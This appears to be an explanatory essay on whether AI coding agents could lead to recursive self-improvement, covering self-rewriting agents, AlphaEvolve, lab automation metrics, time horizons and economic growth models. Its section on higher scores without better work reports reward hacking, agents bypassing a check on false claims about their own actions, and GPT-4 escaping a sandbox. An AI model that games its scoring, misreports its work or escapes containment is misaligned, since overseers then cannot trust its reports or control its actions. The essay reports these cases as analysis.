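- At Level 1, self-improvement is a better use of money than human research and development.
- At Level 2, the improved agent is also a better improver.
- At Level 3, progress keeps speeding up on a constant budget.

Weco claims only Level 1, and outsiders have not yet done much to confirm even that.

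The main run could not have shown Level 2, because the outer agent, which did all the rewriting, stayed the same while the inner agent improved. Weco therefore ran what it calls an ignition test, in which the agent from round 47 rewrote a copy of itself for 50 rounds while the commercial product did the same job. Over three runs each, the self-improved agent averaged 0.780 and the product averaged 0.782.

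The self-improved agent neared its final score after about 20 rounds, while the product took about 40. That could mean it was a faster improver, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs. If the difference is real, it resembles the compiler that searches faster but still runs out of things to find. The original run had also ended at 0.778. When different improvers all stop near the same score, the limit probably comes from something they share, such as the inner agent's model, its budget or the tasks.

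### AlphaEvolve and the 1% saving

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs that people give it and doesn't rewrite its own scaffold. One of those programs was part of the process that trains Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve runs on. So AlphaEvolve had a small effect on its own successor, unlike the self-editing agents above.

A person gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a first program and an evaluator program that scores solutions. Gemini models then propose changes, the evaluator scores them, and the best programs go into a database that the system draws on for further proposals. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, the main arithmetic in a neural network. This made one kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip, 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training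 time by 1%.

Amdahl's law explains why making the kernel 23% faster cut training time by only 1%. Running 23% faster cuts a 100-second job to about 81 seconds, a reduction of 19%. For that to shorten training by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made the kernel infinitely fast, training would still have taken about 95% as long.

A saving of 1% is worth a lot of money on a large training run, but it contributes almost nothing to a feedback loop. If training takes 100 days, the next Gemini arrives one day sooner and is no better at designing kernels. Google could use the saved day for more training and get a slightly better model. For the loop to sustain itself, that model would have to find a further 1% saving that the old one would have missed, and DeepMind has not claimed anything like this.

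The saving in human time may matter more. Google DeepMind says that work on kernels that took experts weeks now takes days of automated experiments. Kernels that experts have already tuned also leave less room for gains than most code. Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a product. According to a customer story on Google Cloud's site, the payments company Klarna used it to double the speed at which it trains its models. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the software company Schrödinger used it to train and run its chemistry models about four times as fast. Sellers pick their best customer stories, so these are a poor guide to the usual gain.

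### Who decides what counts as better

All of these loops depend on a score that people wrote, and writing it can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months working out which goals and scores led it to valid solutions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar experience among researchers who used AlphaEvolve to design monitoring tools for Gemini. They ran a small trial, investigated why results on new data lagged behind the score that AlphaEvolve was raising, fixed the problem and started again. AlphaEvolve still closed about half the gap between their simple first design and the best possible performance.

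Coding tasks come with tests, so agents that fix bugs are easy to score. An agent's ability to improve agents is much more expensive to measure. Weco can measure how well an agent codes by running it once on the test tasks, but to measure how well it improves agents, Weco has to let it make 50 rewrites, run each one on the same tasks, and repeat the whole process several times to rule out luck. Srikanth and colleagues say that a decisive ignition test would have cost too much. Evidence is therefore scarcest for the ability to improve agents, which matters most for seed AI.

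Lower costs would help coding agents improve their own code. In July 2026, the University of Cambridge paper *The Red Queen hypothesis* presented a system in which free, open models did most of the searching and stronger models guided the process. The system came close to ChatGPT at reviewing scientific papers and cut the cost of the search about 13-fold. Nic Lane, one of the researchers, called this "a narrow result".

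### Higher scores without better work

A loop that proposes changes, tests them and keeps those that raise the score will also keep changes that exploit a mistake in the scoring. Zelikman and colleagues once recorded an "accuracy" of over 1,000% because a new improver returned its predictions in a format that their scoring program miscounted. This required no intention to cheat, because producing the odd format once was enough for the loop to keep it.

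The more rounds a self-rewriting loop runs, the more likely it is to accept a change that exploits a flaw in the scoring. Suppose one proposed change in 200 exploits such a flaw and gets a top score. With one proposal per round, the chance of at least one such change is about 33% over 80 rounds and more than 99% over 1,000. Once the loop accepts the change, every later version inherits it.

The same problem appeared in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. When the goal was to stop an agent from making false statements about what it had done, some versions got around the check that detected those statements. In tests of the Self-Taught Optimizer, GPT-4 wrote code that would run outside the restricted environment meant to contain it in about 0.4% of 10,000 attempts, usually with a comment that this was more efficient. Adding a warning did not reduce the rate.

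AIDE² gives some reason for optimism. Weco tested whether its agents' fast kernels stayed fast inside a real training program. The share that lost most of their speed advantage or crashed was 55% for the starting agent, 32% for the final agent and 39% for the product. Nothing in the loop rewarded the final agent's improvement over the starting agent, though with 38 cases it amounts to only about nine fewer failures. Weco calls the failures reward hacking, but some may have been real attempts at faster code that worked only under test conditions.

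The final agent also found that one of the scoring programs crashed whenever a single case failed, and it wrote a fix. Weco takes this as a good sign because the agent fixed the test rather than exploiting it. But the same ability would let an agent change the test in its own favour. The hidden scores, which people had to set up, protected against this better than the agent's good behaviour did.

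### Where the gains level off

Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds seem to use up the improvements available with a given model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) states the general rule that self-revision levels off if the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed, and can keep accelerating only if that set keeps growing. The paper suggests that a rewritten scaffold might enlarge the set even with a frozen model, for instance by giving the agent new tools. Nobody has tested this yet. A test would hold the model fixed, vary only the scaffold, and check whether later scaffolds allow improvements that earlier ones could not reach.

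When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the final Darwin Gödel Machine agent, the agent's score rose from 50% to 59.5% without further rounds of self-modification. The newer model scored only 19% in the original, simple agent. Performance therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and a poor scaffold can hide nearly all of a model's progress. Companies usually schedule safety tests around the training of new models, so a scaffold that an agent has rewritten since the last test could make the same model considerably more capable without anyone examining the result.

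*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field from the end of September that has not been peer-reviewed, similarly concludes that AI systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. This is consistent with the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a frozen rewriter. The survey also finds that existing studies do not show self-improvement that reliably speeds up, which is consistent with the ignition test.

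The loop is already practical for a toolmaker that rents its model, as Weco and the university researchers both did. But the toolmaker still depends on whoever trains the next model. Zhang and colleagues expect agents eventually to rewrite the programs that train their own models, but they left this out because of the computing it would take. An agent can test a new editing tool on fifty bug fixes, whereas testing a new training method requires training a model first.

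## From writing code to doing AI research

An agent that rewrites its own scaffold gets both its goal and its test from people. A frontier laboratory has to set its own goals, and its researchers spend much of their time deciding which ideas should get computing time and whether the last experiment worked. The third claim in the argument that coding tools could lead to seed AI is that skill at coding carries over to this wider job. Observers already disagreed about this claim in July 2025, when Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held an expert workshop on it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes one camp that saw the use of AI in laboratories as a sign that full automation was coming, and another that saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

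### Six phases of AI research

Suppose a researcher suspects that adding worked solutions to the training data would make a model better at physics. Someone first has to decide that the idea is worth the compute. The researcher then designs a fair comparison, perhaps between two small models that differ only in their data, collects the solutions, and writes the code. The researcher trains both models, fixing any runs that crash. If the new model scores two points higher, someone has to work out whether the gain is real and would hold in a model a thousand times larger, and then explain the result to the people who choose the next experiment.

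In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, divides AI R&D into more than sixty tasks across six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. It made this list because O\*NET, the standard American database of jobs, describes a computer scientist's tasks too broadly to show which of them AI has taken over.

Epoch also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 for no use to 5 for full autonomy. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result. Epoch calls these ratings quite subjective and warns that future AI might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which the list would not cover.

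### Writing code and keeping experiments running

AI has advanced furthest in writing code. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June. Before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure counts lines of production code. Other programs produced some of the remaining lines, and people typed the rest. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more if scripts and experimental code are included.

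How often people have to intervene is a better sign of skill. Anthropic has a Claude model judge whether each coding session achieved what the user wanted without corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The true improvement could be smaller, because the judge may miss some of the same errors as the model it judges, and staff may have learned which tasks to give the model.

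Anthropic also gives each new model the same exercise, which is to speed up a program that trains a small AI model as much as possible while still passing checks for correctness. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

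The factor of 52 depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Even AlphaEvolve's faster kernel barely shortened Gemini's training. The exercise is more useful for comparing models, which improved on it about seventeenfold in a single year.

Agents have also taken over much of the repair work. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found that a debugging option was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours, instead of the usual two to three days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that fewer researchers now attend the sessions where its teams help with broken experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. Each active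 experimenter at OpenAI also ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any earlier month since the company began counting in January 2025. The company's supply of compute grew over the same period, so AI does not account for all of the increase.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested Claude's judgement about experiments on 129 moments from its researchers' work. In each, a researcher was investigating an open question, such as why a model had scored badly, and took a direction that turned out to be a detour. Claude models saw the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, chose between the model's proposal and the researcher's. It chose the proposal from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

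These percentages probably overstate the models' judgement, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, and almost any sensible alternative may beat a known mistake. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If research had equal numbers of both kinds of moment, the judge would prefer the models' suggestions about 42% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models were tested on the same moments, and it suggests that models are getting better at judging small steps.

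People still make the larger decisions at both companies. OpenAI classified the text that its researchers' agents produced between January and August 2026 and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. This measure may understate AI's influence, because cancelling a training run takes one sentence while writing its code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up. Anthropic reports that Claude still has large gaps in judgement about which goals to choose. METR's November study of the company found that AI worked mostly as a research assistant, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's view that autonomous contributions may soon matter more.

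### "Leads 26%" and the research intern

In September 2026 both companies published an overall measure of how far they had automated their research. Anthropic rated its own work on Epoch's scale and put 26% of it at level 4 ("leads") in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% was at level 3 or above, and that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area the company measured.

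If more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and 26% at level 4, then AI was collaborating under close direction on about two-thirds of it. The rise from 1% to 26% may exaggerate how suddenly Claude's abilities changed. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude would have raised them all to level 4. The 26% is also a share of the work rather than of progress, and a few decisions about what to train may affect progress more than hundreds of routine repairs.

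Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack workplace chat messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Its own models rated the records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. If a model overrated its own share of a project, every figure would be too high, though that alone wouldn't explain the rise unless the bias also grew.

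In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which relied partly on staff surveys. METR wrote that the report's evidence alone would probably not have persuaded it that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted that conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also recommended larger surveys with more finely graded answers.

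OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Agents can run in parallel and spend hours on failed attempts, so this does not mean they did three-quarters of the research. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes, the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

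The phrase "under human direction" matters in OpenAI's definition because agents often needed help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This figure excludes failed tasks, so the share of all tasks of this length that agents completed alone was smaller still. For example, if agents succeeded at 60% of them and 45% of those successes needed no help, they would have completed 27% alone. Agents that need this much help can still save a researcher a lot of time, but they can't run a laboratory overnight without supervision.

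### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR's time horizon allows a comparison that doesn't depend on a laboratory's own records. METR collects software and research tasks, measures how long skilled people take to do them, and has an AI model attempt each one. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. Length here means the time a person would need, so an agent with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in twenty minutes.

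The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR measured the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025. At 80% success the horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. If success rates follow a standard logistic curve, each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by 1.5. The model would then have a 40% chance on a task of nearly ten hours and about 31% on one of nineteen. Such success rates suit a laboratory that can easily check results and try again, but not one that needs every step of a long project to work.

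The 50% horizon grew from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Anthropic says that the horizon now doubles roughly every four months, down from every seven.

METR estimated Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at "at least" 16 hours, and said this was near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. To estimate the horizon, METR needs tasks that a model often fails, and too few of its tasks are long enough. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was already imprecise, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to add because people have to do them first. Timing three specialists on a task that takes a month of working hours, at $100 an hour, would cost about $48,000. The measure has therefore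 become least informative as agents approach tasks the length of a real research project.

Research is also hard for reasons other than the length of its tasks. Epoch AI contrasts adjusting a small language model, the kind of task found in such tests, with coordinating five projects across a million lines of code when nobody has defined success. An agent could have a horizon of several weeks on tasks with a clear finish and still be poor at deciding when a research question is settled.

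### Good engineering, rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two research questions with no automatic score. Each question came from a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but was not yet public. The first was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was trained on. In this method, which the researchers call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the question without seeing the original paper, and that paper's authors then grade the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

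Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, additional credits for chips, and access to the open web. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computers, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People stepped in only for matters such as a bug in the scaffold, a deadline extension and a request to make the papers readable. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

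The original authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had begun with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' first ideas, but dropped them after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, concluded that no good detector of the kind it wanted existed, and spent the remaining days supporting that conclusion. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this inference from a few failures "a huge leap".

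AI reviewers told the agents about many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again. They also managed their budgets badly. One spent just over a third of its model budget and the other about 40%, though both knew that their drafts fell short. This is evidence that AI agents allocate compute poorly even in one small project, where they only have to decide whether the next experiment should be bigger.

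A different model made similar mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. The model found a realistic dataset, which the Claude agents had hardly used, but spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again produced no new contribution.

Two questions are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had their own solutions in mind. Some of the lead researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the weaknesses they describe are easy to check. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and one had no figures in its main text. The choice of model is a bigger limitation. Anthropic had restricted what its stronger model, Fable 5, could do in frontier AI research, so outsiders could not test it. Such restrictions also let a laboratory sell its best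 coding model while keeping the best research abilities for its own staff.

### Automated alignment researchers

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers, which are agents that work on making AI behave as people intend. In the first, published in April 2026, groups of Claude agents studied how a strong model can learn from a weaker one that makes mistakes. The score was the share of a gap that a method recovered,

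(new score − weak supervisor's score) / (best possible score − weak supervisor's score),

where the best possible score is what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers.

Two human researchers, working for about a week, recovered about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's score and the best possible score. The agents recovered 97%. If the weak supervisor scored 60% and the best possible score were 80%, the humans would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or roughly $22 per hour. They worked perhaps ten times as many hours as the two people, but they worked in parallel and cost less per hour than a researcher. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings.

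However, people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the best method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A second experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), partly addresses these limitations. Researchers at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents chose training data and methods, and had to improve results on several safety tests at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

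Starting the agents from ideas that people supplied did not improve the results, and the paper suggests that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But an agent that can test many methods against a reliable score may find a good one from almost any starting point, so the result doesn't show that the agents' first ideas were as good as an expert's. It does show that agents can design experiments and learn from the results, which goes well beyond coding. They could do neither well enough in the shadow evaluations, where the most obvious difference was that they had no score to improve.

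How much this matters depends on how much of a laboratory's work resembles each experiment. Much progress in AI consists of improving a known measure, such as the accuracy of a model of a given size. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development depends instead on open-ended research. If the share is small, agents that are good only at scored problems could already do most of the work.

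### AI 2027's chain of milestones

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known account of how automated coding would lead to automated research. Its first milestone is a superhuman coder, which does the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The group has since called a similar milestone the "automated coder". Next comes a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments. The third milestone is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is far better at AI research than any person.

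In the scenario, a company reaches these milestones in March, August and November 2027. The scenario's authors said they were very uncertain about these dates. They based the first, for the superhuman coder, partly on extrapolating METR's time horizons, a measure that has now reached its ceiling.

The critical step is from coder to researcher. A laboratory with a superhuman coder can turn any idea into a working experiment almost at once, but it still has a limited number of chips. Suppose it has a thousand ideas, ten of them good, and enough compute to test fifty per round. Picking at random will find one good idea every two rounds, while a researcher whose picks succeed a fifth of the time will find ten per round. Faster coding doesn't close this gap, so the second milestone depends on judgement, which AI researchers call research taste. The scenario allows five months for AI to acquire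 it.

By the summer of 2026 the laboratories had not clearly reached even the first milestone, since people still reviewed the code and intervened in many of the agents' day-long tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz nevertheless estimates, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's November study, that progress is several months ahead of the scenario. He says that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until full recursive self-improvement. He bases this on how fast models are improving, which does not show whether they have acquired research taste.

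### Can AI learn research judgement as it learned coding?

Anthropic argues that research taste may be just another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires, like explaining jokes. It also argues that AI could greatly speed up research without research taste. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is already good at that kind of work.

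Laboratories could plausibly train judgement too. Anthropic's test of next steps uses the outcome of a session to score a suggestion made partway through it, and a laboratory could use the same score as a reward in training. Laboratories have large stores of such sessions and gain more every day. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts found. If AI can recognise good research more reliably than it can produce it, its verdicts could also serve as a reward for training models to do research.

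But Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether those reviewers can distinguish good papers from bad ones. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. One of the outside reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its reviews too much weight. Training a model to get good reviews from such a tool would probably produce papers that review well whether or not they are good, much as Cursor's Composer learned to exploit its scoring.

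A harder problem is that real experiments are slow. If a program's tests take ten seconds, one computer can score a thousand attempts in under three hours. If judging a research decision takes a week-long training run, scoring a thousand decisions one after another takes nineteen years, and scoring them all at once takes a thousand sets of chips. Experiments on small models are quicker, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The agents' method for learning from a weaker supervisor partly failed in this way. Human researchers have the same difficulty, but they learn from far fewer examples.

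Whether AI can learn from so few is uncertain. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment at Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.8 and other leading models played a complex board game and kept notes on what they had learned. After 30 games they had not improved. But the models' weights did not change between games, and training on the same experience might have worked better.

AI's coding ability has carried over to the parts of research that a laboratory can score quickly, including the design of some experiments. The evidence does not establish whether or when AI will be able to choose research problems well. The improvement on Anthropic's next-step test gives some support to those who expect automation, but the test covers only steps within an investigation that a person had already decided to start.

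### What the forecasts predict

Forecasters who appear to disagree by decades are often predicting different events. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, which it describes as a system that works under human supervision to advance AI, by March 2028. It could meet that target with people still involved in the research, and it has not given a probability of doing so. OpenAI met its earlier target for an AI research intern, by its own measurements.

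Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made a forecast about a more demanding step, an AI that builds its successor with no human involvement. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he put the chance of this at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. Such an AI would fit the second reading of seed AI. Anthropic has an interest in the technology looking promising, but Clark also has access to models and results that outsiders lack.

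Time horizons give a narrower forecast. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. Starting from 12 hours in early 2026, horizons that double every four months would reach a working month, about 160 hours, by mid-2027. At the older rate of seven months, they would reach it in spring 2028. Both dates are for a 50% success rate on the kind of task METR sets, so an agent could reach that horizon and still write papers that experts reject.

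The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasting. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that could build its successor might fall well short of that, since it would not need to outperform most judges or schoolteachers. Someone could therefore accept the institute's dates and still expect automated AI research much earlier, provided they believed an AI able to improve itself would take many years to master everything else.

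## Whether the gains would compound

If an AI could do all of a laboratory's research, each improvement to the AI would give the laboratory better researchers but also use up one of the easier ideas. Progress would keep accelerating only if the better researchers more than made up for the harder problems that remained, and the fourth claim on the path to seed AI is that they would. Yudkowsky expressed this balance as a single number, k, but had no way to measure it. Economists have since split it into parts they can try to estimate, though their estimates are still rough.

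### A model of automated research

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a laboratory gets from a given amount of compute. Let R be research effort, the amount of research going on at one time. The usual model, which the American economist Charles Jones developed in 1995 for technology in general, is

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β),

where c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

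The exponent λ (lambda) measures the return to more research effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice they duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is probably lower. If λ is 0.6, doubling R makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by about 29% unless research effort rises.

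While people do the research, R grows only as fast as laboratories can add staff and equipment. If AI did all of it, doubling software efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R would grow in proportion to S. The growth rate would then be proportional to S^(λ − β), which rises with S if λ exceeds β. Economists usually state this condition as r = λ/β > 1. When software and research both grow steadily, r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

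If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling of S takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the eleventh takes three. Software becomes about 1,000 times as efficient in 45 months, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after seven and a half years, so it must stop holding before then.

If β is 0.75, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 1.11 times as long as the last. The thousandfold gain then takes 100 months, and the eleventh doubling takes 17 months. Software improves ever more slowly but without limit, whereas the total gain of Yudkowsky's compiler had a fixed ceiling when k was below 1.

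The first two doublings take 11.6 months when r is 1.2 and 12.7 months when it is 0.8, a difference too small to detect with today's measurements. This weakens Yudkowsky's claim that a self-improving process should either fizzle out or explode. Perfectly steady growth requires r to be exactly 1, but any value near 1 gives years of fairly steady growth.

### Why partial automation gives a weaker loop

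When people still do some of the research, doubling software efficiency less than doubles research effort. Suppose research effort R grows in proportion to S^a, where S is software efficiency and a lies between 0 (AI contributes nothing) and 1 (AI does everything). The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(aλ − β), so progress speeds up only if a × r is above 1, where r = λ/β.

With r at 1.2, a would have to be above 0.83 for each doubling to take less time than the last. If a were 0.5, each doubling would take about 1.15 times as long as the last, so the loop would be weaker than a fully automated one with r at 0.8. Because a measures how strongly research effort responds to better software, not the share of tasks that AI performs, Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" 26% of its research work cannot be used as a value for a.

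The loop is weaker still if AI cannot replace people at all in the remaining tasks. If AI does 80% of the work instantly and a fixed number of people do the other 20% at their old pace, research effort rises at most fivefold, by Amdahl's law. With λ at 0.6, progress becomes about 2.6 times as fast. But with β at 0.5, progress is back at its old pace after about three doublings of S, and still slowing, because ideas keep getting harder to find.

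A laboratory would continue past 80%. Handing over more tasks also raises research effort, so progress can speed up for a while even if r is below 1. Acceleration during the switch to automated research is therefore weak evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, replaces the distinction between full and partial automation with a measure of how much of AI's contribution survives the whole process of building the next system. In his model, gains compound if

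(gain in research productivity from better AI × share of that gain that survives) / (rate at which research gets harder)

is above 1. The share can be high even with people involved, provided they check and adopt AI's results efficiently. It can also be low in a laboratory with no people in the loop, if most of the agents' results fail when someone tries them in a real training run. So the fifth claim, that human work becomes dispensable, is less of a precondition for the fourth than it seems. People can stay in the loop as long as they do not hold back much of the gain.

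### Forethought's estimate of r

Because r compares the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort, economists can estimate it from data on years when people did the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), relying mostly on Epoch AI's analyses of how fast various kinds of software had improved.

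| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

In the last row, for example, the typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. Eth and Davidson warn that this figure is especially doubtful because most programmers were not trying to improve those algorithms.

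They give more weight to image recognition, which is closest to modern AI. Its estimate of r ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so even this estimate does not rule out a value below 1. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, which does not account for changes in their ability. An unpublished early analysis suggested that r was at least as high for language models.

Eth and Davidson then raised the estimates, because Epoch's figures mostly measure how efficiently a developer can train a model to a given standard. The figures leave out better scaffolds and better training after the first stage, which might as much as double r, and entirely new abilities, which might double it again. With these adjustments, their best guess for r was between 1 and 4. Both adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and without them the evidence that r is above 1 is modest.

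Forethought illustrates these values by supposing that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If λ is 1 and r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold within a year. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Lowering λ to 0.6 while keeping r at 3 lengthens them to about 23, 17, 13 and 10 days. So r determines whether progress speeds up, but how abruptly it speeds up also depends on λ, which reflects how much researchers get in each other's way.

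The value of r must also fall eventually, because software on a fixed set of chips cannot improve forever. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect that limit to be just above human ability. Humans were the first species on Earth able to do science, which gives little reason to think they are the best possible at it. They also expect the first AI able to automate research to use far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which leaves room for improvement. If so, r could stay above 1 for many doublings, but this argument does not show how many.

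### Can researchers replace compute?

Laboratories had more chips nearly every year in the period these estimates cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from additional experiments. If a laboratory automated its research but bought no new chips, it would have many more AI researchers and the same compute for testing their ideas. For this reason, Eth and Davidson reduced their best guess for r to between 0.5 and 2, with the threshold of 1 well inside that range.

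Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence in how AI companies divide their spending between people and chips. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can replace people with chips will do so. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. The condition for an intelligence explosion on a fixed set of chips depends on σ:

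- If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for missing compute, and the condition is still r > 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, only part of λ counts, in proportion to the weight of researchers in the work. With r at 1.2, compute could have a weight of at most 17%, by the same arithmetic as for partial automation.
- If σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require β to be below zero, so that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused one.

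The data cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that doubling wages relative to the price of compute would raise compute per employee about sixfold. This estimate suggests that researchers and compute can easily replace each other.

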